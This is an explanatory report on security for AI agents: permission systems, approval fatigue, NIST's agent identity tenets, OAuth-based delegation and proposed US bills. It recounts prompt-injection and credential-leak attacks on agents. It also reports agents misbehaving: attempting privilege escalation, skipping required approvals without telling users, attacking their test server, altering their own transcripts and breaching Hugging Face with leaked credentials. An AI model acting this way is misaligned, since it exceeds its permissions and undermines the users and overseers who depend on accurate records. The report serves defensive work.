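Benchmarks can't show whether such checks are practical in a working organization. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had governed more than 20 agents for eight months at a major cloud provider. The agents help run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. All the authors work for Microsoft.

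The system checks each request at five levels, any of which can refuse it. It checks whether the requester may use the platform, this tool, this function of the tool and these particular values, and finally whether the circumstances permit the request. For example, a rule might let an agent act on at most ten devices, and only during an active incident. An agent also can't do anything that the person it works for isn't allowed to do.

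The paper reports no unauthorized writes (changes to systems or data) during the eight months. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% finished within 8.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. They wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at the 450 daily agent operations listed in the results. The abstract's figure of thousands of daily operations also includes automated workflows.

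The absence of unauthorized writes is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents had no permission to change the core platform or the network devices. When an agent thought a device needed a change, it passed the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people had written, reviewed and tested. This is a sensible design, and other organizations could copy it. But because of it, the result is little evidence of how agents behave when they are allowed to make important changes themselves.

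The measure also relies on the system's own policy to define what was authorized, so a harmful change that the policy mistakenly allowed would be recorded as authorized. The 47 attempts to gain extra privileges, all blocked, are likewise only those the system detected. The study reports no test in which outsiders tried to defeat the controls, and it has no comparison group of agents working without the controls.

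Although self-reported, this deployment shows fairly convincingly that the method is affordable and that people can work with it. Malik and colleagues also found that, even without an attacker, agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set, often because the model had hallucinated abilities. A system that allowed every call not explicitly forbidden would have let some of those attempts through.

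### Approval fatigue

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the system usually asks a person. Too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests carelessly. Michael and Roesner warn that commercial agents ask often enough to create this risk. They base the warning on earlier research into privacy settings and did not measure fatigue among people using agents.

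The five products examined in May and June 2026 tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but a model sometimes decided that approval was unnecessary and did not tell the user. In one case, Claude created a draft email without asking. A draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked.

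One remedy is to save questions for actions that matter. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend stricter control over tasks that people can't undo, such as sending an email outside the organization, than over those they can, such as drafting one. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related calls, as long as each call stays within what the user agreed to. Maya could then give one approval for sending the minutes to the project team, instead of one for each member.

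Progent reduces the number of approval requests by limiting them to added permissions, which made up 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo. Careful review by the user made little difference in those tests. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the system approved every addition, and never when a person reviewed the first policy and each addition. The gap would probably be wider against an attacker who knew how Progent worked and wrote requests that a tired user would find plausible.

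### Who writes the policies

The developer of an agent can write one policy for all its customers, as in CaMeL, whose policies are part of the system's design. That saves users work, but users want different things. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would obstruct a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and be too lax for someone who never wants to share a passport online. For the same reason, a law could require every firm to check its agents' tool calls but could not specify in detail what each firm's policies should allow.

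Users could write their own policies, though few would want to learn a policy language. Six of the 21 systems in the survey let users write policies in ordinary English, and another five predict what users want from the request and its context. Both approaches usually rely on a model to produce the rules, which may not match what the user meant. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial products do better here, although in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it.

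The people who run a tool often know best what could go wrong with it. The cloud provider at first managed all its policies centrally, then let each team write the rules for its own tools, with colleagues reviewing every change. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Speed also matters for security, because staff who wait a week for a permission have a reason to ask for a broader one than they need. The arrangement assumes that every team knows enough about security to write good rules, which Malik and colleagues list as a limitation.

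Some requirements don't fit into rules that only allow or block. A company may let an agent install software on condition that it notifies the head of security afterwards. Joshi and colleagues argue that common policy languages can't directly express such a duty, or settle a conflict between a company-wide ban and an exception granted by the compliance department. Their prototype can do both. It reminds the agent of the duty and alerts someone if the agent misses the deadline. By then the software is already installed, so such a duty is a weaker safeguard than a block.

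### Permissions that change during a task

Agents often discover partway through a task that they need more access. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages. The agent first receives limited access to look around, then uses what it finds to choose a plan that fits its existing permissions. It asks for more access only if no such plan exists.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a fixed upper limit, which they call a ceiling. At time *t*, the agent's permissions are

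*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*,

where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the set of permissions proposed for that moment and *B* is the ceiling that the user set at the start. The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what is in both sets. Maya might set a ceiling of "email anyone in the company" and begin with permission to email only Bob. If the task turns out to involve Carol, the system can add her once the conditions for expansion are met. It can't add an outside address, however persuasive the evidence, unless Maya sets a new ceiling.

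The second safeguard deals with changes in the agent. A user who authorizes an agent to find out why a software test failed bases that decision on the agent's current model, memory and tools. The agent might later acquire a new tool, or save a line from an untrusted document as a permanent rule. Under this proposal, the user decides at the start which changes will leave the permission in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be within the ceiling. The paper proves that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if the monitoring software sees every relevant action and works correctly, but it doesn't test a working system.

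Checking calls one at a time can also fail to enforce a limit that several agents share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. An agent can also buy twice if a purchase request times out and it repeats the request, unaware that the first one went through. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the permitted purchase for one agent before that agent acts, and keep it reserved until the outcome is known.

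### When the policy or its enforcement fails

A policy can be wrong from the start if a model misreads an ambiguous request or a user approves something the task doesn't need. The code will then enforce that policy as reliably as a correct one.

Even a correct policy can allow harm, as the message about the bank account shows. Shi and colleagues say that Progent is not meant to prevent such cases. In their example, an attacker persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user's authorization covers. They also exclude attacks that change what an agent tells its user without causing a forbidden tool call.

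Restrictions can also disappear between the policy and the service that carries out the action. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that correctly allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system then issues a credential that contains only the permission "may send mail". If the mail service checks only the credential, it will deliver any message to anyone, even though every component is working as designed. Either the mail service has to enforce the restrictions itself, or another program has to check them before the request arrives.

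Some actions may never reach the permission check. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools, so the user doesn't have to change the agent's code, but there it can't check calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent directly.

The enforcement software may itself have flaws, and agents could attack it as OpenAI's agents attacked their software server. None of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey comes with a mathematical proof that its enforcement code is correct, and Zhang and Zhang assume that their monitor has no such defects. Michael and Roesner argue that a proof is worth attempting because verifying this small part of an agent would protect a much larger system. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification, the general name for such proofs, ninth in importance among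 their AI security priorities.

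## Identity for agents: NIST's ten tenets and the protocols beneath them

A permission system can apply a policy to Maya's assistant only if it can recognize the assistant's requests. Many organizations prevent this by running agents on an employee's password or on one account that several programs share.

Suppose Alice works in a company's finance department and has an agent that prepares reports on travel costs. If the agent logs in as Alice, the log doesn't show which of them acted, as with Maya and her assistant. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that such a log can't show whether the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The agent also gets all of Alice's permissions, including approving payments, although it only needs to read travel claims. NIST notes that people often create this situation by running an agent on their own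 computer under their own user account.

Sharing an account also makes the agent hard to stop. The company would have to change Alice's password, which would also lock out Alice and any other program that uses it. If five agents share one account, disabling it to stop one of them stops the other four as well.

Agents also give passwords away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes several months of tests by the identity company Okta on agents built with OpenClaw, one of the open-source projects behind the attack on Taiwan. Researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it typed in every email address, password and API key it held. Another handed over an OAuth refresh token and then warned the researchers that someone should cancel it. Okta sells identity software, and single examples can't show how often agents leak credentials. The damage from a leak depends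 on the credential. A thief with Alice's password can do whatever Alice can, while a thief with a token that only reads travel claims for half an hour can do very little.

### From the concept paper to the tenets

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The center asked for public comments until 2 April on how organizations should identify agents, issue and cancel their keys, and let an agent prove its authority for a particular action. The paper proposed no rules. Some of the questions are hard, such as what to do when a user may be allowed to see each of several records but not the combined information an agent produces from them.

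Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said that about 650 responses arrived and that most had dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He added that standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE starts this kind of work.

More respondents favoured extending existing identity standards than replacing them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, planned to add agents to its existing list of identity risks but found this inadequate and wrote a separate framework. People can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials. An agent has no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and is easy to copy in large numbers.

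The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, told NIST that users and agents expect finer control than the identity systems now in place can give them. This criticism applies to what companies have installed as much as to the standards. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reviews the replies to CAISI's separate request for advice on securing agents. It found broad agreement that NIST's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

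NIST has sided with those who want to extend the standards. In an August post on agent identity, it argued that shared passwords and permanent keys are decades-old problems and that the tools for dealing with them already exist. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and that month the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development. The center also decided to cover consumers' agents, which the concept paper had left for later.

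On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten tenets. Booth wrote it with Bill Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST and Tom Clancy of the research organization MITRE.

### What the tenets require

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the ten tenets into fewer, connected requirements meant to counter impersonation, stolen credentials, prompt injection and privilege creep (the gradual build-up of access).

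Every agent should have an identity separate from those of the people and systems it works for, which is the main defense against impersonation. The expenses service can then refuse Alice's agent something it would allow Alice, and a thief who steals the agent's credential cannot pose as her.

The company should also be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Without this link, a separate identity would just be another account that nobody is responsible for. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that outlast their agents and credentials that lie unused until an attacker finds them. If the record shows that Alice launched the agent, the company can ask her whether the account is still needed and close it when she leaves.

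An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Suppose Alice's agent receives access to the payroll for one report in March. If nobody removes that access, the agent can still read the payroll in October. Access that expires automatically prevents this even if everyone forgets about it. Expiry also limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials, such as the tokens in the Salesloft Drift case.

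The tenets separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, as a defense against prompt injection. A hijacked agent may decide to read the payroll, but it cannot give itself permission. Access decisions should also be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same request. CaMeL and Progent, the permission systems described above, follow both principles.

People should approve an agent's actions when the stakes are higher. Their approval matters most for actions that the policy allows but where a mistake could be expensive, such as the first payment to a new supplier. NIST had warned in its August post against asking for approval too often, so the tenet depends on choosing well which actions need it.

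Finally, the system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter and that reveals any tampering. One good reason for this is that OpenAI's agents changed entries in their own transcripts. The log also covers the identity layer, which TechRadar pointed out was missing from the monitoring advice in the October incident practices.

No single requirement stops a confused deputy. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction telling Alice's agent to fetch the payroll. The agent's identity is genuine, so authentication won't stop the request. A record of delegation shows the payroll service that the agent is acting for Alice on a travel report. Under least privilege, her delegation doesn't include access to the payroll. The separate policy keeps the invoice from changing that, and a deterministic check refuses the request however the agent explains it. NIST calls for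 combining these four requirements against such an attack.

Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient", meaning organizations should not rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. The experiments on hijacking support this. NIST expects organizations to apply the ten tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its surroundings, and the data and tools it can use, so the tenets are not a uniform rule. A calendar agent and an agent that pays invoices could follow all ten with very different controls.

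### What NIST says is still missing

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's account doesn't specify which tenets aren't fully met, but the August post indicates where the problems are.

Consumer agents are the most difficult case. A shop has little or no control over the identity of an agent its customer has chosen, and if the customer has shared a password, the shop may not notice that it is dealing with an agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also says that there may be no standards for when and how to ask a person for approval, and that the industry has not settled on a standard way to deploy agents. The specifications for passing limited authority along a chain of agents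 are unfinished.

The requirements for a distinct identity, for tracing an agent to its user and for human approval all appear only partly achievable. Least privilege is more achievable. NIST says organizations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that only one service will accept.

The project will test such arrangements in business and consumer settings with commercially available products. It will end with a practice guide containing example designs, instructions for building them and lessons from the laboratory. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, invites comments as material appears. The center also plans to share its findings with the bodies that write the standards. Guides of this kind are voluntary, and this one will show that a design works in a laboratory without measuring how many intrusions the design prevents.

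### The protocols

The project draws on several existing protocols, each of which handles a different part of the problem.

**OAuth** lets a user delegate permissions to software. Alice logs in to an authorization server, a program her company trusts to issue tokens, and approves the access her agent requests. The server gives the agent an access token to present to the expenses service with each request. The agent never sees Alice's password. A token's permissions are called its scope, and traditional scopes are often as broad as "read expenses". A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more specific permissions, such as paying one supplier up to a certain sum.

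**OpenID Connect** is built on OAuth and handles identity. After Alice logs in, it gives an application a signed identity token that identifies her. Alice's company can use the token to check that the person delegating access to the agent is Alice.

**SPIFFE** does a similar job for software. It issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and an accompanying system, SPIRE, checks each program before giving it one. The expenses service can then confirm that a request came from the company's reporting agent. But a hijacked agent is still the same program, so its identity remains valid. Kantara describes a related problem, "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same.

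**The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** gives agents a standard way to find and use outside tools and data. It has no identity system of its own and relies mainly on OAuth to authorize agents. MCP also lets a tool or agent ask the user for more information partway through a task, a feature called elicitation. A malicious request could ask for the user's password, which would undo the benefit of giving the agent a token instead of the password. The warning in MCP's own rules against using elicitation for sensitive information only helps if developers follow it.

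In Alice's case, OpenID Connect identifies her, SPIFFE identifies the agent, OAuth passes her permission to the agent, and MCP connects the agent to the expenses service.

### One token from Alice to a second agent

Suppose that at 10:00 Alice asks her agent for a report on travel costs from July to September. The agent reads the claims and notices that some from September may be duplicates. It passes those to a second agent that specializes in checking claims.

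The reporting agent should not simply hand over its own token. The expenses service would then see two agents as one, and the checking agent would get three months of claims when it needs one. Instead, the reporting agent can return to the authorization server and exchange its token for a narrower one. OAuth has had an extension for such exchanges since 2020. The two tokens might contain the following:

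| Field | Token for the reporting agent | Token for the checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: whose authority it carries | Alice | Alice |
| Actor: who is using it | Reporting agent | Checking agent, acting for the reporting agent |
| Scope: what it permits | Read travel claims, July to September | Read travel claims, September |
| Audience: which service accepts it | Expenses service | Expenses service |
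| Expiry | 10:30 | 10:05 |

If *S*₀ is the set of things Alice herself may do, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scopes of the two tokens, then safe delegation requires

*S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀ and *t*₂ ≤ *t*₁,

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the expiry times. Each agent in the chain can have the same authority as the one before it or less, but never more, and never for longer. The format of a token doesn't guarantee this. The authorization server has to enforce it by refusing to issue a token that is too broad.

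When the checking agent asks for the September claims, the expenses service verifies the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry. It can then log that the checking agent read the claims on Alice's behalf at the reporting agent's request. If the checking agent asks for the August claims, the service denies the request.

This works well within one company whose systems all understand the same tokens, but the chain can break in several places.

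The exchange extension lets a token list earlier actors as well as the current one, but services must disregard the earlier ones when they decide on access. The expenses service could therefore reject a request because it came from the checking agent, but not merely because an untrusted agent had handled it earlier. If the service records only the subject, its log shows only Alice, and the company cannot tell from it that an agent was involved.

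The chain may also cross into another organization. If the checking agent belongs to an outside firm and consults that firm's database, it will probably use the firm's credential. The database then records a request from the checking agent but nothing about Alice or the permission she gave. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, warns that the problems start when one agent launches a second that calls a third, and it advises companies that depend on long chains to "expect to pioneer".

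Cancelling Alice's permission may not take effect everywhere at once. Many services check a token's signature and expiry without asking the authorization server whether the token is still valid. If Alice withdraws her permission at 10:01, the checking agent could keep reading claims until its token expires at 10:05, or until the next morning if tokens lasted a day. Short lifetimes limit the delay, but then something has to renew the tokens, and whatever can renew them becomes a valuable target for theft.

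Even an unbroken chain doesn't show whether the agents are doing what Alice wanted. The second token lets the checking agent read September's claims, whether it is looking for duplicates or collecting home addresses. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, said at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference that an agent can prove it has been through a valid login even though nobody has verified the specific intent behind its action. This is why identity protocols need the narrow policies described in the previous section.

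### The state of the drafts

Most of the missing pieces are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts may still change or lapse. The table gives the latest status that NIST's documents indicate for each draft, and also lists two finished extensions to OAuth.

| Specification | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
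| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | Ties a token to a key, so that a copied token is useless alone | Finished in 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | More detailed permissions | Finished in 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | An updated version of OAuth, which MCP follows | Draft in February 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the limits of the original request through a chain of services | In development in August 2026 |
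| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Identities for software that works across several systems | Emerging in August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Uses a person's company login to obtain access to another application | Emerging in August 2026 |

DPoP is the most useful of these against token theft. The agent uses a private key to sign a small proof with each request, and the service checks that the proof matches the key named in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. DPoP doesn't help against a hijacked agent, which signs the attacker's request with the correct key. It also fails if the thief takes over the machine where the key is stored.

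Transaction Tokens matter most for Alice's chain, because they are meant to keep the limits of her request attached to it as it passes from service to service. Until the standard is finished and companies adopt it, each company has to build its own version, and those versions may not be compatible. Companies have less excuse for delay inside their own systems, where separate identities, short-lived tokens and DPoP are available now.

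### The guidance of 1 May 2026

Almost six months before NIST published its tenets, six cyber security agencies from five countries published the joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The tenets explain how to build an identity system for agents. The joint guidance also covers whether to give a job to an agent at all, and advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

The two agree closely on access. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes the agencies' instruction to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The agencies treat excessive privilege as a central risk and warn first against broad access to sensitive data. They want organizations to replace permanent credentials and give each agent an identity. They also advise isolating agents and being able to withdraw their access, so that the failure of one doesn't spread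 to others.

NIST's tenets rely more on people than the joint guidance does. The tenets allow an agent to do riskier work if people become involved as the stakes rise. The joint guidance keeps agents away from sensitive work altogether, which avoids some of the approval requests that wear people out but also loses some of the benefit of having an agent. The joint guidance is more realistic for an organization that has not yet separated its agents' accounts from its employees'.

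Many organizations seem to be in that position. According to survey figures from the security company Kiteworks, cited by Zuplo, 63% of organizations cannot enforce limits on what their agents are used for, 60% cannot quickly stop an agent that misbehaves, and 55% cannot isolate AI systems from the rest of their network. Both companies sell products in this field, and Zuplo advises caution about the numbers. If the numbers are even roughly right, the unfinished IETF drafts are not what holds most organizations back, since a company doesn't need a new standard to switch off its own agent.

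### Detailed logs and privacy law

The NCCoE's concept paper proposes recording agents' actions and tracing the prompts and data that led to them. Such logs create a legal difficulty because much of what they record is personal information. Alice's agent reads hundreds of travel claims, and some will include hotel addresses, companions' names or pharmacy receipts. A log that copies everything the agent reads is a second store of that information, and often more people can read the log than the original claims.

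Privacy laws restrict such stores. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In some circumstances people can also have their data erased, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can change.

The tenets call for a record that the agent cannot alter and that reveals tampering. The company can still delete an entry when the law requires it, as long as the log shows the deletion. Under European law, security is also a legitimate reason to keep records, though not to keep everything.

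Storing the record of what the agents did separately from the text they read would remove much of the remaining conflict. The company could keep a brief record that the checking agent read certain numbered claims for Alice at 10:02, under a particular token. This record would contain little about the travellers. The company could encrypt the full text, store it elsewhere, restrict access to a few investigators and delete it much sooner.

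The drawback of this arrangement is that an investigator needs the full text to distinguish a hijacking from an agent's own error. Suppose the company deletes the text after 30 days and the brief records after a year. If it learns of an intrusion 84 days after it happened, as Services Australia did, it can still find out which agent acted and for whom, but perhaps not why. Keeping the text of every task for a year would solve that problem but create a larger one, because an intruder who reached the log would find a year of sensitive documents and possibly credentials.

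The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what logs contain, but a weak reason not to give agents identities. Giving an agent its own identity can even protect employees' privacy. If the agent works under Alice's account, an investigator has to go through everything Alice did that day to find out what the agent did.

### An attacker's own agent

Identity rules do not bind an attacker's own agent. A criminal who downloads Cairn will not register it, attach his name to it or limit its permissions. The NCCoE's concept paper left "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the initial project.

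The rules can't reliably expose such an agent either. A website might admit registered agents and treat every other visitor as a person, but an attacker's agent can claim to be a person. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's group on digital identity risk, considers this one of the biggest dangers. Registration would burden honest operators without identifying the agents that most need to be identified.

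A target can still make an attack harder by using identity controls itself. Attackers' agents often depend on other people's credentials. In Taiwan they guessed passwords, and in the ARTEX campaigns they stole API keys. Strong authentication would hinder guessing, and short-lived tokens tied to a key would be less useful to a thief. Neither would have fixed the flaw in MONAI Label, which let the agents in without a stolen credential.

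The same limits apply to agents that exceed their task with no attacker involved. Even if OpenAI had given each of its test agents a separate identity, Hugging Face would not have recognized them when they used credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had left in a public dataset, because its systems would have attributed the activity to those users. If the credentials had also required a private key kept on each user's own machine, an agent that had found only the credentials in the dataset could not have used them.

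## Federal bills and state laws on agent security in the United States

NIST's identity tenets and the October practices for control incidents are voluntary, so companies can legally ignore them. Four bills proposed in Congress in the second half of 2026 would change that in different ways. One would set technical standards and promote them through federal purchasing, another would register agents with a regulator, a third would let the government order a shutdown, and the fourth would make companies liable for what their agents do.

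| Bill | Sponsors | Who it covers | Enforcement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others | Conditions in federal purchasing | Introduced 9 September |
| AI AGENT Act | Sen. Warner (Democrat) | Consumer agents and large online platforms | Fines and removal from a federal register | Introduced 21 July; sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
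| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Developers of the most expensive models | Fines of up to $20 million a day | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sens. Hawley (Republican) and Murphy (Democrat) | Developers and operators of agents | Prosecution, damages and court orders | Announced 1 October |

Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the next one. In *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress.

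### Standards backed by federal purchasing

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents. An organization that followed them would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of its agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would also cover verifying who built and runs each agent, monitoring in real time for prompt injection and data theft, and withdrawing an agent's access at any moment.

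Much of this overlaps with the tenets NIST published seven weeks later, but the inventory requirement is more distinctive. Gottheimer argues for it on the grounds that employees, suppliers and other software can all start agents on a company's network without the company knowing. Maya's employer, for example, can't cancel her assistant's access if nobody on the security team knows the assistant exists.

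The standards would be voluntary for most firms, but federal agencies and companies that sell to the government would have to follow them when buying and using agents. This could still spread the standards fairly widely, because a supplier that changes its product for one large customer often sells the same version to everyone. Small firms with no government business would feel the least pressure to adopt them.

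An inventory would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. OpenAI knew it was running the agents, and Hugging Face could not have listed another company's agents in its own inventory. The bill is better suited to hijacked and forgotten agents.

Its supporters include the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, and the companies Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox praised the prospect of standards built on the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox sells tools for managing that system and GoDaddy sells domain names, so both have a commercial interest in such standards.

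### A register for consumers' agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly a competition measure. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as consumer protection for online commerce, run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Large platforms would have to give a customer's chosen agent access on the same terms as the customer. In a June statement, Warner argued that consumers deserve a real choice of agents and that the agents must be accountable to the people they serve (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

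The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The right of access comes with security duties. An agent must protect its user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records of its actions. It can't pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed, and the second agent then has the same duties. Users can't waive these protections.

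Under the draft, every provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could use a platform's interface. The draft counts people who run agents for themselves as providers, so someone who ran her own shopping assistant might have to register. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

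Under the draft bill, the FTC "may recognize" independent bodies that would publish standards and check agents against them. This is weaker than Sabin's account, which says the bill directs the FTC to create such bodies. If a body approved an agent, the agent's provider would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but not one funded by fees from the industry as a whole.

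The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds the same main features in the version that Warner introduced on 21 July. It points out that the bill has agents access a platform through a separate entry point instead of operating the customer's browser. That would avoid the problems of shared passwords. NIST would have to identify or write protocols for this kind of delegation, and the June draft gives it 180 days to do so. That deadline is tight because many of the relevant internet standards are unfinished.

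Davis Wright Tremaine warns that each interface the draft requires a platform to open may give attackers another way in. The draft lets platforms set reasonable security standards and reject agents that don't meet them, but a platform that sells its own agent has a reason to reject a competitor's. To limit this, the platform would have to report each refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. The FTC would then have to judge technical security disputes between competitors, perhaps many of them.

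The firm also finds that the bill does not settle who pays when a prompt injection makes an agent buy something its user did not want. The bill would not cover agents in a laboratory's tests. Warner proposed a companion bill for those agents, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of advanced models before release and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that Warner proposed a similar approach for online platforms in the 2019 ACCESS Act, which did not become law.

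### Power to order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to far fewer companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, it covers those that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing, priced at US cloud rates. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year through CISA.

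These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the model down completely. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that DHS could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by a model that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company without the required controls and up to $20 million a day for one that defied an order.

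Ted Lieu bases his case for the bill on an episode in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade measure because it had no defined thresholds for an AI emergency and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The bill would create graduated steps, with a full shutdown as the last resort. In a statement released by Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill's controls to a car's brakes and predicts that developers who have them will win customers in riskier markets.

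Sponsors presented the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill's text is dated 13 July, when hardly anyone outside the two companies could have known about the attack. The bill was written with other emergencies in mind, and it fits the breach imperfectly. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, while Tom's Hardware describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models. OpenAI also learned of the breach a week after the attack had ended, too late for a government order to stop it.

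The bill's reporting requirements might have been more useful. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) says that companies would have to report incidents and preserve forensic records. If the takeover of OpenAI's software server on 26 June had counted as a reportable incident, someone outside the company might have questioned the decision to continue the test.

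A kill switch also cannot stop downloaded copies of open-weight models, which attackers used in some of the autumn campaigns. In an August interview quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu stressed closed-weight models, citing their unauthorized hacks as the reason to pass the bill before the end of the year.

### Why the hacking law fits poorly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. A criminal who points Cairn at a university plainly intends to break in, and a stranger who hides an instruction in a document to get Maya's customer list most likely does too. The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without instructions from anyone.

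Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* explains that the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Under that ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering files or other areas that are off limits, but not by using permitted data for a bad purpose. The agents at Hugging Face entered areas that were off limits by any standard, so authorization is not the difficulty in applying the law to that case.

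Intent is much harder to prove. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its agents had been inside Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the breach would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge under current law.

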